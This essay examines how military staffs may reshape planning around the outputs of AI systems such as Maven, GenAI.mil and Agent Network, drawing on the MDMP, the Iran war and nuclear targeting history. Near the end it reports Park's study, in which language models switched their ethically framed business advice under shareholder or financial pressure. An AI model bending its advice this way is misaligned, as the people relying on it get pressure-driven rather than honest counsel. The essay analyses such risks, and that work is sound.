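# How military organisations may reshape planning around the outputs of AI systems

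## How military staffs plan and where AI now enters the work

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare options and write orders for a commander. Almost everything an army does in war starts as staff work, which moves from an estimate to a plan to an order. Since December 2025 the US armed forces have given commercial language models to more than a million and a half of their people, and their headquarters use AI to summarise intelligence, rank targets and draft plans. Supporters expect faster planning and better plans. Staffs may also gradually change who plans, by what steps and to what standard, because the new way suits what AI can produce. This could happen without anyone choosing it. How likely it is depends a good deal on how staffs already plan.

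### Why commanders have staffs

No one person can take in everything that a military decision depends on. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) lists intelligence that shifts by the hour, the condition of friendly units, the terrain and the supply situation, all of which keep changing as new decisions arise. Armies therefore divide the work. An intelligence section tracks the enemy, a logistics section tracks fuel and ammunition, and engineers track bridges and obstacles. Each is expected to give the commander a judgement rather than raw information.

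That judgement is the running estimate, which the Army defines as "the continuous assessment of the current situation". A section uses it to tell whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is supportable. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO) by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, lists what belongs in one: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units two levels down, enemy activity, civilians and, most importantly, conclusions with their risks. An engineer section's facts might include the location of every set of bridging equipment. From the fact that two of its three sets work, the section might conclude that it can bridge one site by Thursday, but not two. Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs too often present data without conclusions, partly because the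 standard templates put the conclusions last, and that commanders leave meetings without what they need to decide.

### From a mission to an order

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, compares it to a crew-served weapon, which a team masters only with time and training. The process has seven steps. In an invented example, a corps orders a division to secure a river crossing within four days so that a second division can cross and attack.

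The process begins with receipt of mission. The staff reads the corps order, works out how much time it has and warns the brigades that a river crossing is coming, so they can start preparing.

The staff then begins mission analysis, separating what it knows from what it assumes and looking for the gap between what the mission requires and what the division has. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) treats finding that gap as a major purpose of the running estimate. At this river, the engineers have bridging for one site, and the intelligence section places an enemy battalion near the northern site. The staff assumes for now that the southern banks will bear the weight of tanks. It ends the step by restating the mission in its own words.

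Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that differ in some important way. The division could cross in the north, where the road is good but the enemy is waiting, or in the south, where there are fewer enemy troops but the ground is soft. It could also feint in the north and cross in the south, which requires more artillery support.

The fourth step, course-of-action analysis, is the wargame. Officers gather round a map and play through each plan, with one of them acting as the enemy. They work through each move by the division, the enemy's reaction and the division's response. In playing the southern plan, for example, they might find that the guns covering the bridge have to move forward in the same hour that the enemy's guns come within range of it, a problem nobody noticed while the plan was a sketch. The staff then changes the timetable or drops the plan,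 and records the outcome in a synchronisation matrix, a table of who does what and when.

The staff then compares the surviving plans by scoring them against common criteria, here perhaps speed, likely losses and danger to the bridge, and recommends one. The commander approves it, alters it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander has approved a plan, the staff writes the order and briefs the units that have to carry it out.

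Small omissions tend to go unnoticed until late in planning. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies were to follow the same route. When a company commander asked what order they would march in, the senior officers realised they had never decided.

In combat, staffs keep planning after the first order is issued. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, describes three teams inside a division headquarters: a current-operations cell that controls today's fight, a future-operations cell that prepares the next one, and a plans cell that works on what comes after that. In his historical example, also a river crossing, the US 9th Infantry Division passed through another division's lines in Normandy in June 1944, crossed the Douve and pushed on west within days. Under today's arrangement, one cell would have run the passage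 of lines while a second finished the order for the crossing and a third planned the attacks on the far side. The plans cell works out what should happen day by day, and the future-operations cell refines that into blocks of two to four hours. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole MDMP.

Real staffs often fall short of this. Army trainers who observe large division exercises report that most divisions skip the wargame, so a rough concept goes straight from the plans cell to publication. The future-operations cell has only five posts and depends on officers on loan from other sections, who tend not to turn up. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reported that units short of time often leave out steps, and that a decade of observations pointed to a serious loss of planning skill. AI is therefore entering a process that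 staffs were already cutting short, and the baseline for any fair comparison has to be the planning that headquarters actually do.

### Larger wargames, and doctrine

Officers also use the word "wargame" for much larger games, which defence ministries, war colleges and research institutes run over days or weeks. In these, officers and officials play governments or theatre commands in a crisis that may be ten years away. The sponsors want to know whether a strategy holds up, which ships or missiles are worth buying, or whether a new way of fighting should go into the manuals. The division's tabletop game corrects the timetable for this week's river crossing, while a large game can help shape a budget or a war plan. AI agents have begun to play sides in the large games too, which raises a separate question about what such games can prove.

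Doctrine is the published set of principles and procedures from which a force learns how to think about and conduct operations. The central text for Army planning is Field Manual (FM) 5-0, which covers the steps of the MDMP and the contents of a running estimate. Because of it, a captain who joins a new headquarters knows what a synchronisation matrix is and what the wargame will require of her. Schools teach from it and trainers judge staffs by it; the steps Harrell faults divisions for skipping are doctrinal ones. Doctrine changes slowly. Kay (2020) pointed out in *It's Time to Update the Military Decision-Making Process* that the manual then governing the process had not changed since May 2014. The Army has since issued editions of FM 5-0 in May 2022 and November 2024, both before most of its people had an official chatbot. Some doctrine writers now use AI themselves.

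### Which systems fit which steps

A fusion system combines many streams of data into one picture. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon by the data-analysis company Palantir. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box round each possible target, and a person checks the label. The software can then use time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons available to strike the target. In the invented river example, most of this helps with mission analysis, such as finding where the enemy battalion is and whether it has moved since last night.

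A language model works on text, so staffs can use it at almost any step of planning. It can pull the tasks out of a long corps order, condense a night's reports into a draft running estimate, propose courses of action and write the first version of the staff's own order. Richards and Arrington would start with the running estimate, which they call the basic unit of staff work. Developers call a language model an agent when they connect it to other software and give it standing instructions. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) gives the example of a program that runs a scheduled search for a user.

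A simulation agent is different, despite the shared word. It plays a part inside a model of the battle, such as moving the enemy battalion, while the model calculates the outcome. It is best suited to wargames, and there is little public evidence that staffs use such agents in live planning. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for, among other things, "simulating battle scenarios". That phrase could mean anything from a full simulation to a written what-if. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke in September 2026 of adding modelling and simulation to Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

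Products mix these types freely. Maven contains computer vision, language models and tools with which users build their own agents.

### What the Pentagon has fielded

GenAI.mil is the widest deployment. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, opened this portal with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025 (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. According to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (2026), a task force also places technical experts in operational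 units, including the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division, to fit the tools into their daily work.

Officials say that roughly 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI before the GenAI.mil portal launched. The department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports that the portal passed one million users within two months. At the end of August, the department put the total at over 1.7 million, out of more than three million personnel. In September, a deputy undersecretary gave the same total and guessed that about half a million of those people use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, Graham (2026) published an article headlined *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The 1.7 million and 2 million figures can both be right only if the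 portal gained several hundred thousand users in a very short time or the officials were counting different things.

For now, these figures show how common the tool has become in military offices, but they don't measure how many planners use it or how many operational plans it has been used for. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, whereas staffs do most of their planning for real operations on secret networks. Harper reports that the Pentagon intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

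Agent Network is closer to operations. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" under an AI strategy that also sets deadlines for adopting new models. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In MDMP terms, this combines updating running estimates with drafting options. The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. MeriTalk reports that the department wants human-supervised agents to support operational planning as well as targeting.

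The launch is documented, but it is hard to establish how much of this is running. Much of the release is in the future tense. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status. Richards and Arrington, however, writing in October, describe Agent Network in the present tense, as a system already at work.

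Thunderforge is a planning project in the narrower sense. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs it with the AI company Scale AI at the Pacific and European commands. The best-known figure about it comes from a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, aimed at intelligence, operations and plans staffs. The 36 per cent is the vendor's own claim about planning speed, and it doesn't show whether the plans are better or worse.

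Maven has by far the longest record. It grew out of a 2017 project to find possible targets in drone video, and every US combatant command now uses it. CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper puts the number at more than 100,000 by September 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a formal, long-term budget programme. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and the department is now adding data on force readiness, supply and budgets, after learning in the Iran war that it needed to plan against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

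### The war with Iran

That war, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that on 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Stanley gave the same total of targets in a speech covered in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Kane and Chaudhry give 13,000 as the number of strikes, but the official figures are for targets, and one target can take several strikes.

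A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven grew by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the campaign, and that daily traffic at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The spokesperson also said that Maven can draft summaries of intelligence reports and possible courses of action.

"Course of action" can mean something narrower than it does in the MDMP. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that staffs could now go from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target", all in one system. By Klare's account, these courses of action cover the direction of attack, the munitions and similar details for a strike unit. At the river, that would be a plan for hitting one enemy battery, whereas a course of action in the MDMP would settle whether the division should cross in the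 north or the south.

Claude's role is less certain than the headlines suggest. Palantir integrated it into Maven in late 2024, when Anthropic was the only leading AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a Washington Post report, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) traces the account of Claude's use to two unnamed sources and notes that the Pentagon had not clarified what the model did. A source told CBS News that Claude was used chiefly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, while people still ran the targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Other models may also have been involved,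 as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports an official's statement that Grok contributed to 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. Summarising, an ordinary staff task, is the best-supported of these uses. It is plausible that Claude also proposed targets, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, its intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. According to Klare's summary of that assessment, the site was also on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause, and Klare himself says AI's role is unclear.

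The Pentagon was by then trying to remove Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and hours before the first strikes President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal, but Claude was not among the additions when GenAI.mil expanded a few days later.

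### Other armed forces

Most of the public detail is about American forces, but other countries use AI tools too. CSIS reports that NATO allies use Maven, and Stanley says the Pentagon is working with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few other allies to help them avoid mistakes it has already made. Israel used several AI systems in Gaza. According to a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, cited by Tech Brew, one of them could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year without it. Generating targets, which was also much of what Maven did over Iran, is one part of a campaign plan.

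## What it means for planning to be reshaped around a machine's output

When software multiplies the number of proposed targets, a headquarters has to change how it works. Staff must check the targets, rank them and match them to aircraft, and a board that used to approve them one at a time is now too slow. Staffs have always changed their work to suit new equipment, often with good reason. The risk discussed here is narrower and needs a fairly strict definition, because a loose one would include routine changes such as adopting a new spreadsheet.

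A machine's output has reshaped planning when three conditions hold together:

1. A routine, a role or a standard changes.
2. It changes to fit what the machine can produce or read.
3. The change persists when the output is missing, or when the staff knows that the output is poor.

Michigan State University's website *Organizational Routines* defines a routine as a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent action by several people. Interdependence distinguishes a routine from a personal habit. A captain who uses a chatbot to tidy her slides has changed only a habit, but if a section stops writing conclusions in its running estimate because the software has no field for them, it affects other sections that rely on those conclusions.

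In the river-crossing example, the staff scored its plans on speed, likely losses and danger to the bridge. Suppose it gets software that estimates speed and losses but cannot estimate danger to the bridge. After a few months, the staff has dropped danger to the bridge from its comparison table. Then the network fails for a week, and the officers fill in the two remaining columns by hand. They now judge plans only by what the software can estimate, even when they work without it.

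This counts as reshaping even if the plans are no worse. The shorter table may be an improvement if the old bridge scores were guesswork, but nobody considered whether they were.

### Automation bias, delegation and ordinary reform

Automation bias is an error a person makes on a particular occasion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that the term applies only when evidence against the machine is within the person's reach. In the weak form, the person doesn't look at that evidence. In the strong form, they see it and follow the machine anyway. The paper cites a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. An officer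 reading the two-column table has no such instrument to consult, so she can be alert and sceptical and still not notice that danger to the bridge has been left out.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes something similar in targeting. He imagines a system that filters out the competing possibilities and shows the commander a single "best" target, which the commander can only approve. He argues that this differs from automation bias, in which the person sees the alternatives but weighs them badly. He offers examples but no data. The distinction still affects the remedy, because training in scepticism may help an officer who gives a recommendation too much weight but does little for one who never sees the other options. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must display the alternatives.

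Procedures can also produce deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, attribute most over-reliance to human error rather than to the software, except where procedures require operators to carry out recommendations without thinking. This exception is close to institutional automation bias, in which an organisation builds deference into its procedures and culture. Reshaping is broader than that bias, because a staff can change how it plans, for example by dropping a column from a table, without deferring to the machine.

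Open delegation also differs from reshaping because it requires a deliberate decision. A commander who allows an air-defence system to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person can explain that decision and withdraw the permission. Talbert accepts machine speed in such cases. Reshaping can transfer influence without any such decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on decisions. US weapons policy barely addresses this problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous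 weapons but not software that gives commanders ranked courses of action.

Sensible reform is the hardest of the three to separate from reshaping, because it also changes routines to take advantage of a tool. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) gives a good example of such reform. Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, once inherited an order to merge several reporting streams into a new decision tool. The order named no point of contact and had gone to the wrong office several times, so it was weeks overdue when it reached him. He would have AI route such tasks, because software with access to the organisation charts and regulations would do it faster and more accurately. He would keep a human owner for each task and wants officers to frame the problem themselves before they open the tool.

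A reform like this has a stated reason, and the office can reverse it if the reason turns out to be false. If the software starts sending tasks to the wrong people, the office goes back to routing them by hand. This is why the third condition mentions output that the staff knows to be poor. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* sets out the usual hope that software will take over technical detail and people will spend more time on higher-level choices. A headquarters can check whether its officers spend their time that way.

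### Three traditions of operational thinking

*Decline of Operational Art* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by the US Army officer Marco Lyons, gives the fullest account of how AI might change the thinking behind a plan. It began as a reply to an article about a 2022 Pentagon wargame, set in 2034, in which China invaded the Philippines and won. Lyons, who had played on the American side, wrote that the American planners had failed to relate their efforts to the enemy's centre of gravity, meaning the source of its strength, freedom of action or will to act. He wrote that they had also confused decision points, where a commander has to choose, with decisive points, where action brings a marked advantage. As part of the remedy, he proposed that commands use AI first for terrain and information management, then for centre-of-gravity analysis, and later for developing courses of action.

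Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who both teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, reply in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Lyons treats one tradition of operational thinking as if it were the only one. They describe three main traditions.

Planners in the Anglo-American tradition break an enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities, then look for the points where an attack will do the most damage. At the river, they might discover that the enemy battalion depends on one ammunition depot and decide to strike it.

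German military thought relies on the *Schwerpunkt*, or point of main effort, and on *Auftragstaktik*, in which the commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. On this view, commanders create the decisive place by recognising an opening and concentrating forces there in time, so an analyst can't find it in the data beforehand. A division working this way might probe both crossing sites and send the bridge to the one where the probe went better.

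In Soviet operational art, planners treated the enemy as a system to put under pressure throughout its depth. They calculated how many crossings, guns and follow-on units they needed to stop it from recovering.

Sookermany and Slensvik think AI fits the centre-of-gravity approach best. Network mapping, pattern recognition and prediction could all give planners a clearer analysis of parts and links, which that tradition already values. Improvisation and a feel for the right moment are much harder to put into a form that a machine can read. As software structures more of the work, planners may practise those skills less.

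The argument is persuasive for the German tradition and weaker for the Soviet one, whose force ratios and supply rates look at least as easy to compute as a centre of gravity. It also depends on the software, because a network-mapping program needs nodes and links, while a language model can write about the *Schwerpunkt* as readily as about anything else. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another. It contrasts GAMECHANGER, a tool that mainly finds Pentagon policy documents for people to read, with models that draft text and may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal effect. A staff has far less to adapt to with the search tool than with the drafting models.

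Sookermany and Slensvik also describe a "checklist effect", in which planners turn their attention from exploring the problem to completing the process. Student teams that follow the standard procedure often arrive quickly at similar centre-of-gravity analyses and similar courses of action. When instructors press them to ask what sustains the enemy's system, or how its leaders understand risk, their analyses often change. In several exercises, the teams that spent longer exploring the problem reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

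They worry most that AI will strengthen this effect. If a system keeps presenting certain patterns and courses of action as the clearest, planners may adjust their understanding to match. A plan would then be coherent because of its "alignment with system outputs", even if nobody had understood the situation.

Their evidence is their own experience of teaching and of experimenting with planning. They give no figures and don't compare staffs that use AI with staffs that don't. The student exercises show how templates can affect planners, but templates are much older than language models. The slower teams reached different conclusions, which weren't necessarily better. The checklist effect seems well observed, and any staff officer would probably recognise it. The prediction that AI will make it worse is reasonable but still needs testing.

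### Three hard cases

When a staff stops calculating march times by hand because software does it better, the change is usually plain reform. Whether it is depends on what the officers do when the software fails. If they work out the times with a map and ruler, or at least mark them as unchecked, they have kept their standard. If they publish the order without march times because the software normally supplies them, they have abandoned the standard along with the hand calculation, and the change counts as reshaping.

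The word "better" also needs care when a planning step has more than one purpose. A wargame exposes clashes in the timetable and teaches the officers their own plan. Software might find more clashes without teaching the officers the plan.

In another headquarters, the staff keeps the comparison of courses of action as a step but only signs what the software produces. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish the routine in principle, which people use to guide and account for their work, from the routine as particular people perform it on a particular day. Here the manual still requires a comparison that the officers no longer make. The first condition concerns the routine as performed. Talbert blames both the command climate and the design of the screen for such approval. If questioning a target takes five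 clicks and approving it takes one, he writes, approval becomes the default.

Whether the signing officer is at fault is a separate question. Press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that listed potential targets in Gaza, described analysts approving names within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong on this point. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check, the resulting errors were wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. A headquarters can therefore have a step where officers only sign, even if none of them is biased. To test for reshaping, one could watch how quickly officers sign on a day when everyone knows the data feed is out of date. If they sign as quickly as usual, the third condition holds.

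The last case is a staff that rewrites its questions so that the tool can answer them. The intelligence section used to ask whether the enemy battalion would fight for the northern site or fall back. It now asks how many vehicles are there tonight, because the software can count vehicles. A narrower question is sometimes an improvement. For example, "Will the southern bank bear a tank?" is more useful than "Is the south any good?" The change becomes reshaping when nobody is responsible for the old question. This is probably the most serious of the three cases, because the plan can rest on a poor understanding of the enemy even if every answer is correct.

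### Removing the tool, or swapping it

One thought experiment for cases like these is to suppose that the tool disappears tomorrow and the staff has to produce a plan by Friday. If the staff returns to its earlier questions and criteria, perhaps slowly and reluctantly, the tool was an aid. If it tries to reproduce the tool's format by hand, the tool has made a lasting change to how it plans. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of such a change, since a division that lost its radios would also struggle.

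In the other experiment, the staff receives an equally capable tool with different tendencies, while the river, the enemy and the mission stay the same. If the officers' idea of a good plan shifts over the next few months towards the kind of plan the new tool tends to produce, they were taking their standard from the software. If their idea does not change, the standard may be their own or may be left over from the first tool. Telling which would require knowing how they judged plans before they had either tool.

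It is realistic to assume that models from different vendors have different tendencies. Park gave 20 business dilemmas to small models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is within the legal limit but rising, and must choose between continuing and halting production. With neutral wording, both models always chose the option that Park had classed as consistent with their training in safety, honesty and similar values. He then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. OpenAI's model switched its majority recommendation in 15 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Anthropic's in one of 60. These rates don't carry over to current models planning a river crossing, but they show that changing vendors can change how much the advice shifts when circumstances change. The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude during the Iran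 war was a change of this kind, although no public study has tracked its effect on planning.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting reshaping has five premises, and each is open to dispute.

1. Routines favour what they can represent. Officers put their effort where there is a column to fill. The Norwegian exercises support this, and Canter sees the same habit in national security agencies that force outside problems into predictable internal processes, which he calls "grooved" thinking. Organisational frames, the shared ideas of which problems count, push the same way. Canter hopes that flexible software could reverse the habit and let the process adapt to the problem.

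2. Militaries adopt routines for reasons other than proven effectiveness. The Pentagon's AI strategy sets deadlines for adopting new models, and Lyons illustrates the benefits of AI planning with an imagined corps operation. There is sometimes real evidence of performance, however. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. That is a striking result for targeting, but it doesn't tell a commander whether a campaign plan is any good.

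3. Machine outputs carry authority and have systematic tendencies. Some of the authority comes from the form. Park notes that a recommendation arrives with its justification attached and suits a manager who is short of time. Research that Jovchevski and colleagues review finds more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. The tendencies matter because random errors would not push a routine in any particular direction.

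4. People and procedures do not reliably correct those tendencies. Kahn and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them revise their answers. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than comparable members of the public did. But they were not yet officers, and they could see both the target and the advice, whereas a planner may never see what the software left out. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, so better software could make correction rarer.

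5. The changes feed on themselves and are hard to reverse. Feldman and Pentland argue that performances create and modify the routine in principle, so a comparison that officers only sign today may be what the next manual describes. Meanwhile the officers get less practice at comparing plans. Talbert expected in January 2026 that purchasing and doctrine decisions over the following 12 to 18 months would fix how people work with these systems. On the other hand, the Pentagon brought in other AI suppliers within months of its break with Anthropic, so at least the models are replaceable. Restoring a skill or an old routine may take much longer.

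If all five premises hold, planning can drift towards what the machine produces without anyone deciding that it should. People would still make many small decisions, each for a good local reason. One officer might delete a column, another might approve a template, and a school might update a lesson.

The argument assumes that officers will not reliably notice what the software leaves out, and that old planning routines are hard to restore. If officers did reliably notice the omissions, a force could use quite lopsided software for years and keep its own idea of a good plan. And if the old routines were easy to restore, any drift in that idea might last only until the next software contract.

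## Why organisations plan for what they can calculate

Long before any staff had a language model, governments tended to do what they already had procedures for. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, developed this observation into his organisational process model. In this model, a government is a loose group of large organisations, each with its own standard procedures. Leaders can start, stop or choose between procedures, but they can seldom get a response that no organisation has prepared. The same procedures also produce the leaders' information and list of options, so part of the choice is made before the leaders meet.

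In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a limited air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Planners had classed the missiles as mobile, so some might be gone when the bombers arrived, and the Air Force would not promise to hit them all. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Analysts later looked more closely and found that moving a missile would take days, and the limited strike became an option again.

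The main criticism of the model is that it treats routines almost entirely as limits. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that routines also let an organisation do complicated things that none of its members could do alone. Without the MDMP, for example, a division's staff officers would struggle to get thousands of vehicles across a river in the right order. Stephen Krasner had objected earlier, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), that leaders can overrule their organisations when they care enough, so blaming routines excuses the leaders. Both objections narrow Allison's claim but don't refute it, because a routine can work very well and still omit some consideration, and a leader can overrule her staff about an omission only if she knows of it.

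In *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974), John Steinbruner described a related habit in individual officials, which he called "grooved thinking". People who handle the same sort of problem every week sort each new case into one of a few familiar types and apply the usual response. Canter applies the phrase to whole agencies. The habit saves a lot of effort and usually works, but when a case fits none of the types, the official may file it under the nearest one without noticing the difference.

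### Blast, fire and the nuclear war plan

Grooved thinking can even affect what an organisation believes about physics. A nuclear weapon over a city knocks buildings down with its blast wave and sets the city on fire. For decades, US strategic nuclear war planners calculated the blast in great detail and left out the fire. Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford University, set out to explain this omission in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) and summarised her answer in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005).

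Eden is concerned with mass fires, often called firestorms. A nuclear explosion starts many fires at once over a large area. Together they heat a huge volume of air, which rises, and cooler air rushes in from the edges at hurricane force and feeds the flames. At Hiroshima, a 15-kiloton bomb burned out 4.4 square miles within hours. Eden writes that fire from modern weapons would, under most circumstances, do damage two to five times farther out than blast.

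Eden's explanation relies on two ideas, the organisational frame and the knowledge-laden routine. A frame determines which problems count, how people describe them and what a solution has to look like. Eden adapted the idea from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who wrote about communities of engineers, but she begins with an organisation's history and goals, which shape whom it recruits (*Response to My Critics*, 2006). A knowledge-laden routine is, roughly, a procedure with facts about the world built into it, so that people can use it without knowing where the facts came from.

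The focus on blast damage dates from before the Second World War, when American air officers planned to hit particular factories and installations with high explosive. Weick (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, attributes this approach's early lead to opposition to bombing civilians, an interest in industry as the basis of war, practice at attacking ships and the army's tradition of marksmanship. American bombers later burned Japanese cities, but target assessors kept thinking about structures and the force needed to bring them down. In a letter published in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), the physicist Harold Brode, who spent decades studying nuclear blast, writes that the official surveyors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed several times that fire had interfered with assessing the blast damage.

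Planners then used their knowledge of blast to give each target a code based on a vulnerability number. St. Ledger (2017), in *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists*, an introduction written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains how to read these codes. In the code 12P0, the 12 means the target has an even chance of damage at a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch. The letter gives the type of pressure and how sharply the chance of damage changes with it. The final digit shows how much the duration of the blast matters. The curve behind these codes was fitted to data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, both of which had burned.

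Later weapons tests mostly drew attention further away from fire. Lewis (2005), who planned several of the Defense Department's tests, recalls in the same exchange of letters as Brode that engineers kept experiments on ignition separate so that the effects would not interact, and that most of the test structures were theoretical models rather than copies of Japanese buildings. As the new results replaced the Japanese data, fire seemed less important. The physicist Theodore Postol put it more rudely, saying that everything had burned down and these people were worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall (quoted in Cunningham's 2005 review of *Whole World on Fire*).

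Each year of work made blast easier to predict. Fire looked too unpredictable to be worth studying, so research money went elsewhere and fire stayed unpredictable. Weick calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also affected hiring. Brode notes that civil engineers who understood structures helped develop the early targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire did.

### The attempt to add fire

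Planners had reasons for leaving fire out, some of them reasonable. They said that fire depended on the weather and other conditions, which made it harder to predict than blast. Some argued that fire would reach no farther than blast for the targets they cared about. Once a method for predicting fire existed, the targeting community asked whether the difference would justify the time and cost. Vice Admiral Michael Colley thought the attack was already devastating enough. "Fire is gravy," he said, in a passage from Eden's book that the physicist Peter Zimmerman singled out in his reply in *Book Review on Fire* (2005).

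In the late 1970s, Brode began working on a method for predicting fire damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for some of the early work, and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for more. The public argument about nuclear winter, which began in late 1983, brought further money. Brode's main insight was that a mass fire is large enough to create its own environment, so conditions on the day matter much less than earlier researchers had assumed. He also expressed fire damage in terms of the existing vulnerability number, so that planners could add it to a procedure they already used.

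Brode's team worked with two defence agencies and the nuclear planning staff to predict combined blast and fire damage for 50 sample targets and then for 300. The government came close to adopting the method in early 1991 but shelved it by the end of the year. According to Eden, this was because the Cold War was over and senior officers were not persuaded that the change was necessary or feasible. Weick also cites budget cuts and the rotation of personnel.

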